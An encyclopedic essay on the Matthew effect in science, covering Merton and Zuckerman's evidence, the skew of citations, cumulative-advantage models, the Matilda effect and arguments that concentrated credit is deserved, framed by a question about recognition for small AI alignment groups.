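# The Matthew effect: how scientific credit concentrates on the eminent, and what that means for small groups in AI alignment

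## What the Matthew effect is and how scientists earn credit

The Matthew effect is the tendency of well-known scientists to get more credit than little-known ones for comparable work. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will receive more and those who have not will lose even what they have. Credit here means recognition from other researchers for a contribution. They give it most simply by naming someone as the source of a finding, and also through citations, prizes, jobs and grants.

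Merton wrote about the natural sciences, but the same question comes up in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some of that work comes from large labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Some comes from small groups, meaning independent researchers, nonprofit teams and university groups without a large lab's name, computing power or access to models. If readers give a large lab more credit than a small group for equally good work, the small group has less reason to do the work or to publish it.

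### Why recognition matters to scientists

A company that invents a better process earns money by controlling who uses it, through a patent or secrecy, whereas scientists mostly publish their findings. Merton (1988), in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, described the seeming paradox that scientists make a finding their own by giving it away. Before publication, nobody else can tell whose finding it is. After publication, anyone may use it for free, and in return users name the source. Merton traced this bargain to the seventeenth century, when Henry Oldenburg, editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, persuaded researchers to print their results instead of keeping them secret, in exchange for public acknowledgement that the results were theirs.

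A citation therefore directs readers to the earlier work and gives its author a small amount of recognition. Merton treated citation as the most common and most basic form of recognition. Medals, named professorships and election to scientific societies rank higher, and the Nobel Prize higher still. At the top he put the handful of people, such as Newton and Darwin, whose names stand for a whole era.

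In Merton's account, scientists' salaries, promotions, and access to equipment and staff derive from recognition. Bucchi gives a very direct example in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*. In 1996, a committee of British experts turned down a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto. Two hours later, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that Kroto had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the committee reversed its decision and gave him the money, presumably because of the prize.

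The same bargain explains why scientists care so much about publishing first. A researcher who gets scooped, meaning that someone else publishes the same finding earlier, has done the work but risks losing the credit.

### Zuckerman's interviews and Merton's 1968 paper

Most of the evidence in the 1968 paper came from another sociologist, Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed American Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. She interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States, according to *Scientific Elite*, her later book based on the research. The American Institute of Physics catalogues the interviews as the *Nobel laureates on scientific research project* (1964). According to its entry, Zuckerman asked each laureate to describe the events that led to the discovery and the parts other people played in it, a question likely to bring out stories about credit.

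The laureates kept saying that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit," one physicist told her. Merton gave some weight to the fact that this complaint came from laureates, since the bias they described worked in their favour. An overlooked researcher who made the same complaint might just be resentful.

Merton identified the effect in papers that scientists of unequal reputation write together and in multiple discovery, where two or more people make the same finding independently. He explained more fully in 1988 that he chose these cases because showing that credit has gone to the wrong person requires two contributions of about the same quality, and these cases come closest to supplying them.

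On joint papers, readers tend to remember the name they already know. A laureate in medicine said that when readers know none of the authors, they look at the acknowledgements, find thanks to a senior person for advice and encouragement, and conclude that the work came out of that person's laboratory. Laureates knew about this and tried to correct it. Some declined to sign papers they had worked on. Many listed a junior colleague first, and did so far more often after winning the prize, though one admitted that people would credit him for the whole thing even if his name came last. Two laureates thought that juniors who went on to do good work of their own got proper recognition in the end, and that the early association with a famous name could even help them.

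Merton later added a case with citation counts. In the 1960s the biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby wrote a pair of papers, as equal partners by their own account, and the journal published them back to back. Hubby's name came first on the paper about the method, and Lewontin's came first on the paper that applied it to natural populations. By 1985 other authors had cited Hubby's paper about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. The pair attributed the gap to Lewontin being much better known among population geneticists, the main audience. The case is weaker than they suggest, because the papers differ in content and a reader interested in natural populations has a reason to cite the second one whoever wrote it.

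Merton claimed that when scientists independently make the same discovery, the more famous one usually gets the main recognition. One physics laureate had been irritated as a young man when a famous physicist got the credit for something he had also worked out. Once he was famous himself, he suspected that people were crediting him with ideas that others had had first. Merton called this a rough-hewn justice because the early losses and late gains offset each other, but he pointed out that only scientists who eventually become famous benefit from it.

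Merton had little evidence for this second claim. He proposed testing it by finding cases where scientists of markedly unequal rank had independently made the same discovery, then comparing how soon and how widely other authors cited each version. As far as he knew, nobody had yet done this. In 1968 he had only the testimony of a few dozen very successful people about their own careers, and scattered survey results that pointed the same way. This evidence makes the effect plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

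The paper carried only Merton's name. When he reprinted it in 1973, he wrote that he had drawn on Zuckerman's study so heavily that "the paper should have appeared under joint authorship", and he repeated the admission in 1988. In 1968 he held a named chair at Columbia, where Zuckerman had finished her doctorate three years earlier. The founding paper on misplaced credit is therefore a fair example of the problem it describes, although the mechanism differs a little from the one in the interviews, because Merton left off the junior author's name rather than readers forgetting it.

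### The forty-first chair

The French Academy decided early in its history to limit itself to forty members. Merton borrowed the phrase "forty-first chair" from a French book about the Academy to describe the position of equally talented people who were not members. Descartes, Pascal, Molière, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust were all in that position. The Academy left some of them out because it judged badly, but Merton thought the larger cause was the fixed number of places. When more than forty people deserve a place, some will miss out however good the judges are.

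The Nobel Prize has the same problem. Merton thought that the committees rarely honoured poor work but could not honour all the good work. Because the rules do not provide for posthumous prizes, many omissions became permanent. Dmitri Mendeleev, Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oswald Avery never won. In a generation with many great scientists, some can go without the prize even though their achievements are far greater than those that won it when there was less competition.

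This matters for credit because honours have sharp edges and merit usually doesn't. The last person to get a chair and the first person to miss one may be nearly indistinguishable in ability, yet one of them becomes an academician and the other doesn't. The gap also tends to last. A Nobel laureate remains a laureate for life, and the title keeps attracting attention and money long after the work that earned it. (Merton did see an upside, in that famous names help important findings to get noticed.)

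### How skewed output and credit are

In 1926 Alfred J. Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who write *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*², which became known as the inverse square law of scientific productivity. Under this law, for every 100 scientists with one paper there would be about 25 with two, 11 with three, and one with ten. Roughly 61 percent of all scientists who publish anything would have exactly one paper.

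Merton reported that, in a variety of disciplines, some 5 or 6 percent of publishing scientists produce about half of all papers. Lotka's law gives that figure if we assume a ceiling on how many papers one person can write. With a ceiling of 200, scientists with eleven or more papers make up 5.5 percent of the total and write almost exactly half of the literature. A higher ceiling makes the concentration stronger, and some scientists have written far more than 200 papers. Lord Kelvin published more than six hundred, and the mathematician Arthur Cayley almost a thousand.

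Citations are a closer measure of credit than the output Lotka's law describes, and they are even more unequally distributed. Merton cited a count by Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, that covered some nineteen million articles from 1961 to 1980. Only 0.3 percent of them had more than a hundred citations. Of the articles cited at all, some 58 percent were cited only once.

Recent measurements look similar. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, collected Google Scholar citation counts in September 2026 for scientists at eight universities, including Princeton, Cambridge and ETH. Depending on the university, the most-cited tenth of scientists held between 53 and 69 percent of the citations, and the less-cited half held between 3 and 7 percent. The Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount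 and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, compared with 0.84 for global wealth in 2021. These figures exclude anyone with fewer than 500 citations, to leave out most students and junior researchers, and Frahm and Shepelyansky subtracted 500 from everyone else's count. When they included everyone at Princeton with at least one citation, the coefficient there rose from 0.80 to 0.89.

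Output remains concentrated too. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021, and weighted articles in prestigious journals much more heavily than those in ordinary ones. By that measure, the top tenth of scientists in a discipline usually produced between a third and somewhat more than half of its output. Their share grew from the 1990s to the mid-2000s and has stayed high since.

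### Why a skew does not prove a Matthew effect

It's tempting to read these numbers as a measurement of the Matthew effect, but a skewed distribution is only a fact about who has how much at a given moment. Cumulative advantage is a claim about how the distribution came about: earlier success raises the chance of later success, so that small early leads grow. A status effect is a claim about a particular piece of work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, define it as the difference in recognition that comes from a person's place in a status ranking when the quality of the work is the same. The Matthew effect, in Merton's original sense, is a status effect that favours people who are already well known. (Usage varies. Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, apply "cumulative advantage" to what happens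 within one person's life and "Matthew effect" to inequality between people.)

A skew can exist without either of the other two. Suppose that nine scientists write one paper a year each, and a tenth works faster and writes ten. All the papers are equally good, and each gets five citations. The tenth scientist holds 53 percent of the citations after the first year and still holds 53 percent after the fortieth. That share hasn't grown, and nobody has received a citation for being famous.

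Some researchers think real science is a lot like this. *Publish or perish*, a statistical analysis of scientific output, calls this the "sacred spark" hypothesis, the idea that scientists differ greatly in ability and motivation and that their output differs accordingly. *Frozen Footprints* (2008) presents a related argument by Seglen. Ability may follow an ordinary bell curve in the general population, but scientists are likely to come from its extreme end, and Seglen holds that skewed distributions are intrinsic to extreme kinds of human effort.

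The historian of science Derek Price produced the same shape with a model in which papers that already have citations are more likely to attract new ones, and quality plays no part. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) notes that this model reproduces the real distribution of citations with surprising accuracy, using just two parameters. If talent and snowballing can each produce this distribution, its shape alone can't show which of them did.

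Citations are also skewed within a single scientist's work, which differences in fame between authors can't easily explain. Frahm and Shepelyansky looked at the individual articles of 15 Nobel laureates, including Einstein and Feynman. On average, the most cited tenth of a laureate's articles had 71 percent of that laureate's citations, and the least cited half had 2.7 percent. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Normalized fractional Hirsch Index and Modified Pareto Law*, found a similar pattern for 95 laureates, with about 14 percent of the papers earning about 86 percent of the citations. This inequality is at least as steep as that between colleagues at one university, even though the same name is on every paper. Some papers came out before the laureate won the prize, and co-authors change from paper to paper, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

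To detect cumulative advantage, researchers have to look at how inequality changes over careers. Allison and Stewart (1974), in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, reasoned that if success makes further success more likely, scientists who started out together should become more unequal as they age. They compared older American scientists with younger ones and found that the older ones were more unequal, both in recent publications and in citations. The method's weakness is that the older and younger scientists were different people, who trained and looked for jobs in different decades.

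Allison, Long and Krauze (1982) repeated the exercise with real cohorts of chemists and biochemists. Inequality in publications rose with age, but inequality in citations did not. Citations are the better proxy for credit, so this result counts against the idea that credit brings more credit. It doesn't refute the idea, because they also showed mathematically that cumulative advantage need not make a group more unequal. Inequality grows in their model when advantage builds up faster for some people than for others.

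Newer data show the same pattern for output. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious, competitive national fellowship. They found that inequality in publications rises steadily with career age, while inequality in the number of co-authors shows no comparable rise. The finding may not apply to researchers who haven't won such an award, and it doesn't show whether inequality in citations also rises.

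Cumulative advantage can occur without a status effect. Suppose a good early paper brings a grant, the grant buys better equipment, and the equipment leads to a better second paper, which readers cite purely on its merits. The scientist's lead has grown, though nobody misjudged the work. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish two effects of a rise in status. It can change how people perceive work of a given quality, and it can bring in resources that make later work better. A status effect can also occur without cumulative advantage. A prize might win a scientist's older papers some extra citations for a year or two and have no further consequences.

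Advantage accumulates only up to a point. Merton noted that 49 percent of the future American laureates who worked in universities were at five of them when they did their prizewinning research, though those five employed less than 3 percent of American faculty. He suggested reasons why the share wasn't even higher, such as talented young researchers moving away to escape the shadow of their elders, and poorer universities putting their limited money into one or two strong departments, but admitted that these were speculative.

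Status effects are the hardest of these to observe, because the best-known scientists are often the best scientists and often have the best students and laboratories. Comparing famous and obscure researchers therefore doesn't isolate the effect of status. A better test would be to present the same work under a different name. Merton had one story of this kind, in which the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a manuscript to the British Association for the Advancement of Science and his name was left off. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found that it had merits after all when they learned who had written it. Merton conceded that next to nothing was known in 1968 about how often editors and referees behave like this, and that the subject was still largely one of anecdote and "heavily motivated gossip".

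## The case that eminence brings undeserved credit

The complaint against concentrated credit is that famous scientists get credit for work that other people did, and those people lose credit they had earned. This gain and loss match the two halves of the verse from Matthew. Losing credit probably harms a career more than gaining it helps, because the loss tends to come early, before a scientist has a reputation to fall back on. Bucchi reports that Merton thought the effect penalised scientists at the start of their careers.

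Lewontin and Hubby's pair of papers is the clearest example of both parts. Lewontin's received about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310. Merton quotes the two men as saying that people who cited Hubby's paper nearly always cited Lewontin's too, but many cited only Lewontin's. If every paper that cited Hubby's also cited Lewontin's, then about 215 papers, or 41 percent of those citing Lewontin's, did not cite the companion paper that explained the method. Lewontin and Hubby also thought the gap reinforced itself, because the extra credit made Lewontin even better known.

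Famous scientists may get credit for a paper even when their names are left off it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had an Indian student, S. K. Roy, who ran important experiments on improving strains of rice. Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95 percent of the credit, but expected people to conclude either that the research was no good or that Haldane had done it. Merton doesn't report whether this prediction came true.

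In *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, Handfield and Zollman (2025) built the same bias into a model of two-author papers. Readers in the model sometimes give the senior author all the credit, regardless of the order of the names. Handfield and Zollman assumed the size of this bias and did not measure it.

Stephen Cole, a sociologist who worked with Merton at Columbia, came closer to measuring the effect. He compared papers by American physicists that were of roughly equal quality, judged by their eventual citation counts. Papers by authors with bigger reputations were more likely to be cited within a year. But fame may also raise the eventual count. If it does, the famous authors' papers were a little worse than the others, and Cole understated their advantage. Experiments that change only the author's name avoid this problem.

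### How a small lead becomes a large one

A few misdirected citations would hardly matter if the errors evened out over a career. The argument that they don't even out depends on cumulative advantage, which Price put in mathematical form in 1976 in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. Price started from the Pólya urn, a game in which a player draws a ball at random from an urn holding balls of two colours, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to come up again.

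The colours can stand for two equally able scientists, Anna and Ben, and the balls for units of credit. Each scientist starts with one unit, and each new unit goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the credit they already hold. They therefore have an even chance of getting the first new unit. If Anna gets it, she holds two of the three units and has a two in three chance of getting the next.

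After two new units, Anna has both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Ben has both with the same probability, and they have one each the remaining third of the time. After three new units there are four possible splits, each with probability 1/4. In general, after *n* new units, all *n* + 1 possible splits are equally likely. Any particular order in which Anna gets *k* of the *n* units has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is.

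An even split is therefore no more likely than Anna getting everything. In the long run, her share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It ends below 25 percent a quarter of the time and above 75 percent another quarter, so in half of all runs one of two equals gets more than three quarters of the credit. If each unit were an independent coin toss instead, her share after a thousand units would almost always be between 45 and 55 percent.

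Early luck matters most. The winner of the first coin toss ends up with the larger share in three out of four runs, and with two thirds of the credit on average. Once the two of them together hold a hundred units, one more unit changes either share by less than a percentage point.

Merit does have some influence if we change the game slightly. Suppose Anna's work is 10 percent better than Ben's, so each unit of credit she holds attracts new credit 10 percent faster than each of his. By the time they hold a thousand units between them, she typically has nearly twice as much credit as he does, which is far more than a 10 percent difference in quality seems to justify. But Ben is ahead in about a third of runs.

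Price thought the Pólya urn was too harsh for many real cases because it punishes failure as well as rewarding success. He argued that not publishing a paper is a non-event and shouldn't lower anyone's later chances. In his version, each urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing a red ball counts as a success and adds another red ball, while drawing a black ball adds nothing and ends play.

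Suppose a thousand researchers each play this game. On average, 500 draw black immediately and have no successes, about 100 have nine or more, and about ten have 99 or more. The expected number with exactly *n* successes is 1,000/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). For large *n*, this is close to Lotka's inverse square law, even though everyone started with identical prospects.

### Stars who were merely lucky

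Urn models show how a lead grows but not how one scientist's work first comes to stand out. Heesen (2016), in *Academic superstars*, asked how much of the difference between scientists' work could be due to luck.

In one of Heesen's simplest models, every scientist has time to run an experiment *n* times, and each run either works or fails. The stars are the scientists whose runs all work. An average scientist's run works with probability α, and a good scientist's with a higher probability β. If a proportion *p* of scientists are good, a given star is good with probability *p*βⁿ/(*p*βⁿ + (1 − *p*)αⁿ).

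If average scientists succeed in 80 percent of runs and good ones in 90 percent, about 11 percent of the average scientists and 35 percent of the good ones will succeed in all ten runs and become stars. If one scientist in ten is good, only 27 percent of the stars are good. If one in a hundred is good, the share falls to 3 percent. Heesen proved that it can fall as low as you like if good scientists are rare enough. Stardom is still evidence of ability in these examples, since good scientists are three times as likely to achieve it, but most stars are average scientists who were lucky.

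Heesen's main model adds readers who ignore fame. They prefer papers with more evidence and can only read so many, which is enough to turn small differences between papers into large differences in readership. In a large community with papers at every level of evidence, where scientists repeat two kinds of experiment, one extra repetition of both at least doubles a paper's average readership. A paper with five repetitions of each averages at least sixteen times as many readers as a paper with one of each.

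It's odd to call this credit undeserved, because the widely read paper really is better. But readers, employers and funders also take its success as a sign of ability and expect the author's next paper to be as good. They have no reason to expect that if the author was merely lucky, and Heesen argued that nobody can tell the lucky stars from the competent ones by their past performance.

This seems too strong for people with long records. In the example where one scientist in ten is good, a second perfect year would raise the chance that a star is good from 27 to 54 percent, and a third would raise it to 79. But these figures hold only if one year's success doesn't affect the next. If last year's stars get better jobs and equipment, some of their later success comes from that first lucky year, and a long record is weaker evidence of ability than it seems.

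The same process can reward cheating. *Cumulative advantage and the incentive to commit fraud in science* presents a later mathematical model in which questionable research practices can benefit a researcher over a whole career, even when the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from any single paper.

### The Matilda effect

In these models, anyone can be lucky, but Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, argued that real science has systematically denied credit to women. She called this the Matilda effect, after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who observed that the harder women worked, the more the men around them profited. Rossiter also considered "Harriet effect", after Harriet Zuckerman, but rejected it because she thought a full professor at Columbia could not represent the obscure and exploited.

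Rossiter complained that Merton had focused on the half of the verse about those who have, and had then described how useful the arrangement was. He had even suggested that little-known scientists could get their ideas noticed by passing them to famous ones. She thought this advice was cynical because it taught people to work within an unfair system rather than change it.

Several of her cases are the kind of multiple discovery that Merton wanted to study. In 1905 Nettie Stevens, of Bryn Mawr College, and Edwin Wilson, of Columbia, both discovered that chromosomes determine sex, but textbooks credit Wilson. Agnes Pockels, who had no formal scientific education, wrote to Lord Rayleigh in 1890 about her observations of surface tension. Rayleigh had her letter published, but he still generally gets the credit for the discovery.

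Other cases involve collaborators. Frieda Robscheit-Robbins worked with the pathologist George Whipple for thirty years and co-authored nearly all of his publications. Whipple shared the 1934 Nobel Prize in Medicine with two men at other institutions, and gave part of his prize money to her and two other women who had assisted him. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and realised in 1939 that their results amounted to nuclear fission, but Hahn alone received the Nobel Prize. He wrote in his autobiography that the prize was for work he had done by himself or with Fritz Strassmann. Ruth Hubbard did independent work on the biochemistry of vision before she married George Wald, who worked on similar problems. After Wald won the Nobel Prize in 1967, people attributed her earlier work to him too.

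Rossiter chose these cases because they support her point, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She acknowledged exceptions, including Marie Curie and Maria Goeppert Mayer. Goeppert Mayer shared the 1963 Nobel Prize in Physics for work she had done as an unpaid volunteer at the University of Chicago. Sex and status are also hard to separate. Pockels was both a woman and an unknown amateur writing to one of the most eminent physicists in Britain, and an unknown man might have fared no better.

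Counts across whole populations avoid the problem of selection but have others. The *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, published in the 1970s, had about 2,000 entries, of which 25 were for women. Much of that gap must reflect how few women could get scientific posts. The sociologist Jonathan Cole argued in 1979 that women's lower academic rank was fair, because women who earned doctorates in 1957 had published less and been cited less than comparable men. Most critics were unconvinced, according to Rossiter. Cole's argument is partly circular, because if readers under-credit women, low citation counts result from that bias and can't prove lower merit.

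Newer evidence covers far more people. Nettasinghe, Alipourfard and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, compared how much recognition women and men get from other authors relative to how much they give. Women got less in return than men in all six fields they plotted. The gap was largest in political science and economics, and smallest in psychology. These figures don't control for the quality or subject of the work, so they don't show how much of the disparity is undeserved. Controlling for ability might not settle the matter either, because Heesen warns that the usual statistical controls assume credit rises linearly with competence, and in his model it rises much faster.

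### How a prestigious employer adds to the lead

Nettasinghe and colleagues ran the same comparison for institutions. Authors at the world's top 100 institutions were a minority, but in every field they received more recognition, relative to what they gave, than other authors did. A prestigious employer can produce this advantage in several ways, only some of which involve readers misjudging the work.

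Money is one advantage of eminence. Merton reports that ten universities received about 28 percent of the $4.4 billion that the US government spent on academic research in 1981. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Success in Science*, describe how this advantage renews itself as scientists use prestigious articles to win grants, which pay for more articles. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar called this the credibility cycle.

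Talented people also concentrate at a few universities. In 1983 two thirds of the 500 students with graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation chose to study at fifteen universities. The five universities where so many future laureates did their prizewinning work kept 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, but only 28 percent of their other PhDs. Merton thought that good colleagues bring out the best in each other, and that people at well-connected places hear about new work sooner.

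Visibility looks most like a status effect. Cole found that among physicists with little reputation of their own, work from top-rated departments spread faster than comparable work from elsewhere. The department's name seems to have made up for the reputation they didn't yet have, though better-connected colleagues may also have helped.

This makes the decision about who gets in, which usually comes early, very important. Merton worried that schools and universities reward people who are unusually good for their age. Those who develop late look ordinary, get less support, and may come to believe they are ordinary. He expected the damage to be worst for poor students, because richer families can keep a slow starter in education for longer. The evidence on late developers is thin. In one sample of 120 university physicists, thirty had started slowly, and five of the thirty became highly productive.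 Merton said it was a matter of judgement whether five was few or many. The sample also left out everyone who had already given up.

### Whether the gap grows over a career

In 1974, Allison and Stewart tested for growing inequality among some two thousand American scientists. Frota and colleagues applied the same test to their Brazilian fellowship holders and found that the Gini coefficient for publications rose by only 0.019 for each decade since the PhD. At that rate, three decades would add about 0.06 to a coefficient of around 0.4, so most of the inequality in this group was there early on. Inequality in the number of co-authors was higher, at around 0.6, but it fell between ten and twenty years after the PhD, then rose and levelled off.

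The results also varied between fields. Inequality in publications rose steadily with career age in biology, engineering and the health sciences, but the trend was weak in the applied social sciences and the humanities. The process may therefore depend on something laboratory sciences have more of, such as expensive equipment and large research groups.

Inequality within a cohort could also rise with age because some members stop publishing while the rest continue at the same pace. Zuckerman and Merton thought that scientists who get little recognition tend to move into teaching or administration, and that successful ones carry on with research. Unequal credit might cause these moves, but people could equally be leaving work they weren't good at.

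The test can also miss real cumulative advantage. In the two-scientist urn, the spread of possible shares widens quickly and then levels off. After ten new units, the variance has already reached five sixths of its eventual value. Researchers who began observing at that point would see little further growth and might conclude that advantage doesn't accumulate. This may be one reason Allison, Long and Krauze found that inequality in citations didn't rise with age. A cleaner approach is to compare people who were nearly equal before one of them got lucky, as Bol and colleagues did with scientists just above and just below the cut-off for a grant.

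### What the models assume, and what limits the gap

The urn's results depend on new credit arriving in exact proportion to existing credit. If existing credit attracts new credit less strongly, equals drift back towards an even split, and if it does so more strongly, one of them eventually gets nearly all the credit. In the simple urn, Anna and Ben also never retire, new rivals never appear, and readers never check whose work was better, so they can't learn that they've backed the wrong person.

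Price's assumption about citation is also open to doubt. *Learning and the structure of citation networks* argues that scientists read the best-known papers and cite what they have read, rather than seeking out papers because others have cited them. The two processes produce similar citation data. If so, the unfairness arises when scientists choose what to read.

Real advantages don't always grow, either. *What Is the Matthew Effect?* points out that the rich and poor sometimes gain or lose together, and that the poor occasionally catch up. Merton agreed that the gap can't widen forever. He compared careless projections of it to the forecast that every man, woman, child, cat and dog would become a scientist if current growth rates continued.

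Merton saw other limits besides young scientists leaving and poorer universities specialising. He thought established scientists might not want very talented juniors nearby, for fear of being replaced. Isaac Barrow was an exception, giving up his Cambridge chair at 39 in favour of the 27-year-old Isaac Newton. Even a rich university has to divide its money, which leaves some departments poor and gives rivals an opening. Governments may also spread research money more widely because voters dislike seeing it all go to a few places.

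Merton also mentioned an unpublished study by Donald Hood, which found that the rated quality of American university departments could change substantially in quite a short time. Such changes limit how long a department can stay among the top rated, but they come too late to help scientists who have already left research for lack of recognition.

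## The case that concentrated credit is deserved or useful

Defenders of concentrated credit make three independent claims. Eminent scientists may do better work, and so may have earned much of their credit. Readers with little time may need famous names to find the papers that matter. And a famous name may make a finding more useful to other people, which would make extra credit fair even when an unknown scientist has found the same thing.

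### Whether recognition follows quality

In *Scientific Output and Recognition*, Cole and Cole (1967) examined how physicists' recognition related to what they had published. According to Merton, the Coles found that in American physics, good work brought recognition more often, and in greater measure, than mere quantity did. Merton took this as a sign that physicists largely rewarded what they said they valued.

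The Coles' case depends heavily on their use of citations to measure quality. *When journal editors play favorites* (Heesen, 2017) notes that they defended this practice and that later critics attacked it. As in Stephen Cole's comparison of physics papers, fame may have raised the counts, so part of the link between quality and recognition may be a link between two kinds of recognition. A defender of the Coles can answer that the two kinds come from different people. Many separate authors decide what to cite, while a prize committee is small and has time to study the work, so their agreement is some evidence that both can recognise good physics, though weak evidence, because both could be following reputation.

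Some of the Coles' other results suggest that reputation did matter. They scored physicists on how well colleagues across the country knew their work. Nobel laureates scored 85, other members of the National Academy of Sciences 72, winners of lesser awards 38, and physicists with no awards 17. This fits the merit view, since prizewinners may have done the work most worth knowing. But the Coles found that when physicists who did high-quality work won a more prestigious award than any they already had, their work became better known. The sociologist Diana Crane found that highly productive scientists at a major university got recognition more often than equally productive ones at a lesser university. Crane counted papers without judging their quality, though, so the major university's papers may have been better.

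Zuckerman and the Coles also found that scientists whose early research was recognized were more productive later than those whose work wasn't. The recognition may have helped them, or they may have been abler to begin with. By 1973, according to Kwiek and Roszka, the Coles themselves saw prestige, visibility and resources as part of a feedback loop with productivity. Their work supports the conclusion that physicists could usually tell good work from bad and rewarded it accordingly, but it doesn't rule out that famous physicists also got extra credit for being famous.

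A more direct test would compare the next papers of stars with those of unknown scientists. In *Academic superstars*, Heesen argued that this test can't work, because only other academics can judge how good a paper is, and they rate a star's paper more highly whatever its merits. Judges who don't know who wrote each paper would avoid much of this problem, so Heesen's conclusion that nobody can show most stars to be competent seems too pessimistic.

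### When nobody can read everything

Merton's defence of the effect started from readers' lack of time. He cited research showing that any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. The American Psychological Association found that, within a couple of months of publication, about half of the reports in core journals had reached 1 percent or less of a random sample of psychologists, even counting people who only skimmed them. No report had reached more than about 7 percent.

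Readers need a quick way to choose what to read, and the author's name is one. In the same study, the authors' identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' reading choices. One laureate said that a student's paper might go unread without the laureate's name on it, but that adding the name might get the work noticed and leave the student with too little credit.

Independent rediscovery also helps a finding get noticed, because readers who miss one version may see another. Merton tentatively suggested that one announcement by a famous scientist might draw as much attention to a finding as several by unknown ones.

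Merton thought readers had good reasons to follow famous names. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young men under other Nobel prizewinners, and laureates typically said their training had taught them to pick important problems. Many also held back papers that fell short of their standards. The biologist Seymour Benzer recalled that Max Delbrück asked Benzer's wife in a letter to tell him to stop writing so many papers, and Benzer did stop. Merton added that the process partly confirms itself, since readers who expect a paper to be important read it more carefully and get more out of it.

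Choosing papers by famous authors helps chemists as a group only if the papers they drop are usually worse than the ones they pick, because a chemist who reads 50 articles a year has to drop one to add another. Merton knew that this could go wrong. The Royal Society rejected John James Waterston's paper on the velocity of molecules as "nothing but nonsense". Joseph Fourier waited 13 years for the French Academy to publish his paper on heat. Gregor Mendel was so disappointed by the lack of response to his papers on heredity that he refused to publish his later results. Merton wrote that when readers defer to a name regardless of the work, the effect becomes an "idol of authority" and holds back knowledge. These cases don't show how common the problem is, because we only know about the neglected papers that somebody eventually rediscovered.

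Attention to a newly prominent author can also bring recognition to their neglected work. *The golden leap* (Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen, 2025) studied economists who published in one of the discipline's top five journals for the first time. Citations to their earlier papers rose around that time, much more for women than for their male co-authors on the same article. If economists had undervalued the women's earlier papers, the new attention corrected part of the mistake, though only for women who got into a top journal.

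The Coles made a bolder claim, that science needs stars to maintain consensus. In a passage that Heesen quotes, they wrote that without consensus scientists "would go off in hundreds of different directions", and that a field's stars determine which ideas are acceptable. Stars could fill this role even if most of them were merely lucky, as long as everyone believed they were competent. Heesen compares this to a noble lie, but doubts that stars are necessary. In a community of up to a hundred or so, researchers can learn for themselves whom to trust, although it would be harder to combine the results of many such communities.

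Consensus can also form around the wrong ideas. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists exploring an artificial world. Each scientist collected data, fitted a small neural network to it as a theory, and sometimes copied parts of others' theories. When the scientists strongly preferred theories that seemed successful, they dropped poor explanations efficiently but searched a narrower range and missed better ones. They also overestimated their theories more, because they could judge them only on data they had already collected.

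The simulated scientists responded to how well a theory seemed to perform and knew nothing about its author's fame. Fame is probably a less reliable guide to a theory's quality, so following it might do more harm, but the simulations don't test this. Merton could also reply that his argument was about noticing existing findings, whereas the simulations are about choosing which theories to build on next.

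### Strevens's argument that the extra credit is fair

Merton defended the attention that famous scientists get, but he thought the extra credit was unjust to the individuals who lost by it. Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, defended the credit too. Strevens started from a puzzle. Scientists, including the famous ones who benefit, regard the Matthew effect as a pathology, yet they go on giving credit in just this way. He proposed an explanation on which the effect "turns out to allocate credit fairly after all". The argument goes roughly like this:

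1. Scientists deserve credit in proportion to what they actually contribute to society.
2. A finding contributes more when other people have good reason to trust it, because they can use it sooner and with less checking.
3. A finding has more initial credibility when it comes from a scientist with a record of success than when it comes from an unknown.
4. A successful scientist who announces a finding therefore contributes more than an unknown who announces the same one, and deserves more credit for it.

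The principle about contribution comes from Strevens's earlier work on why scientists reward whoever is first, where he called it "plainly fair". He thought the claim about credibility needed no argument, and the second premise connects the two. As Heesen sums it up, a star's name makes a paper more trustworthy, and this earns the star the additional recognition.

This would also explain why scientists complain about a practice they take part in. They complain because they see no difference between the contents of the two papers, but when they decide which finding to rely on, they also consider who made it.

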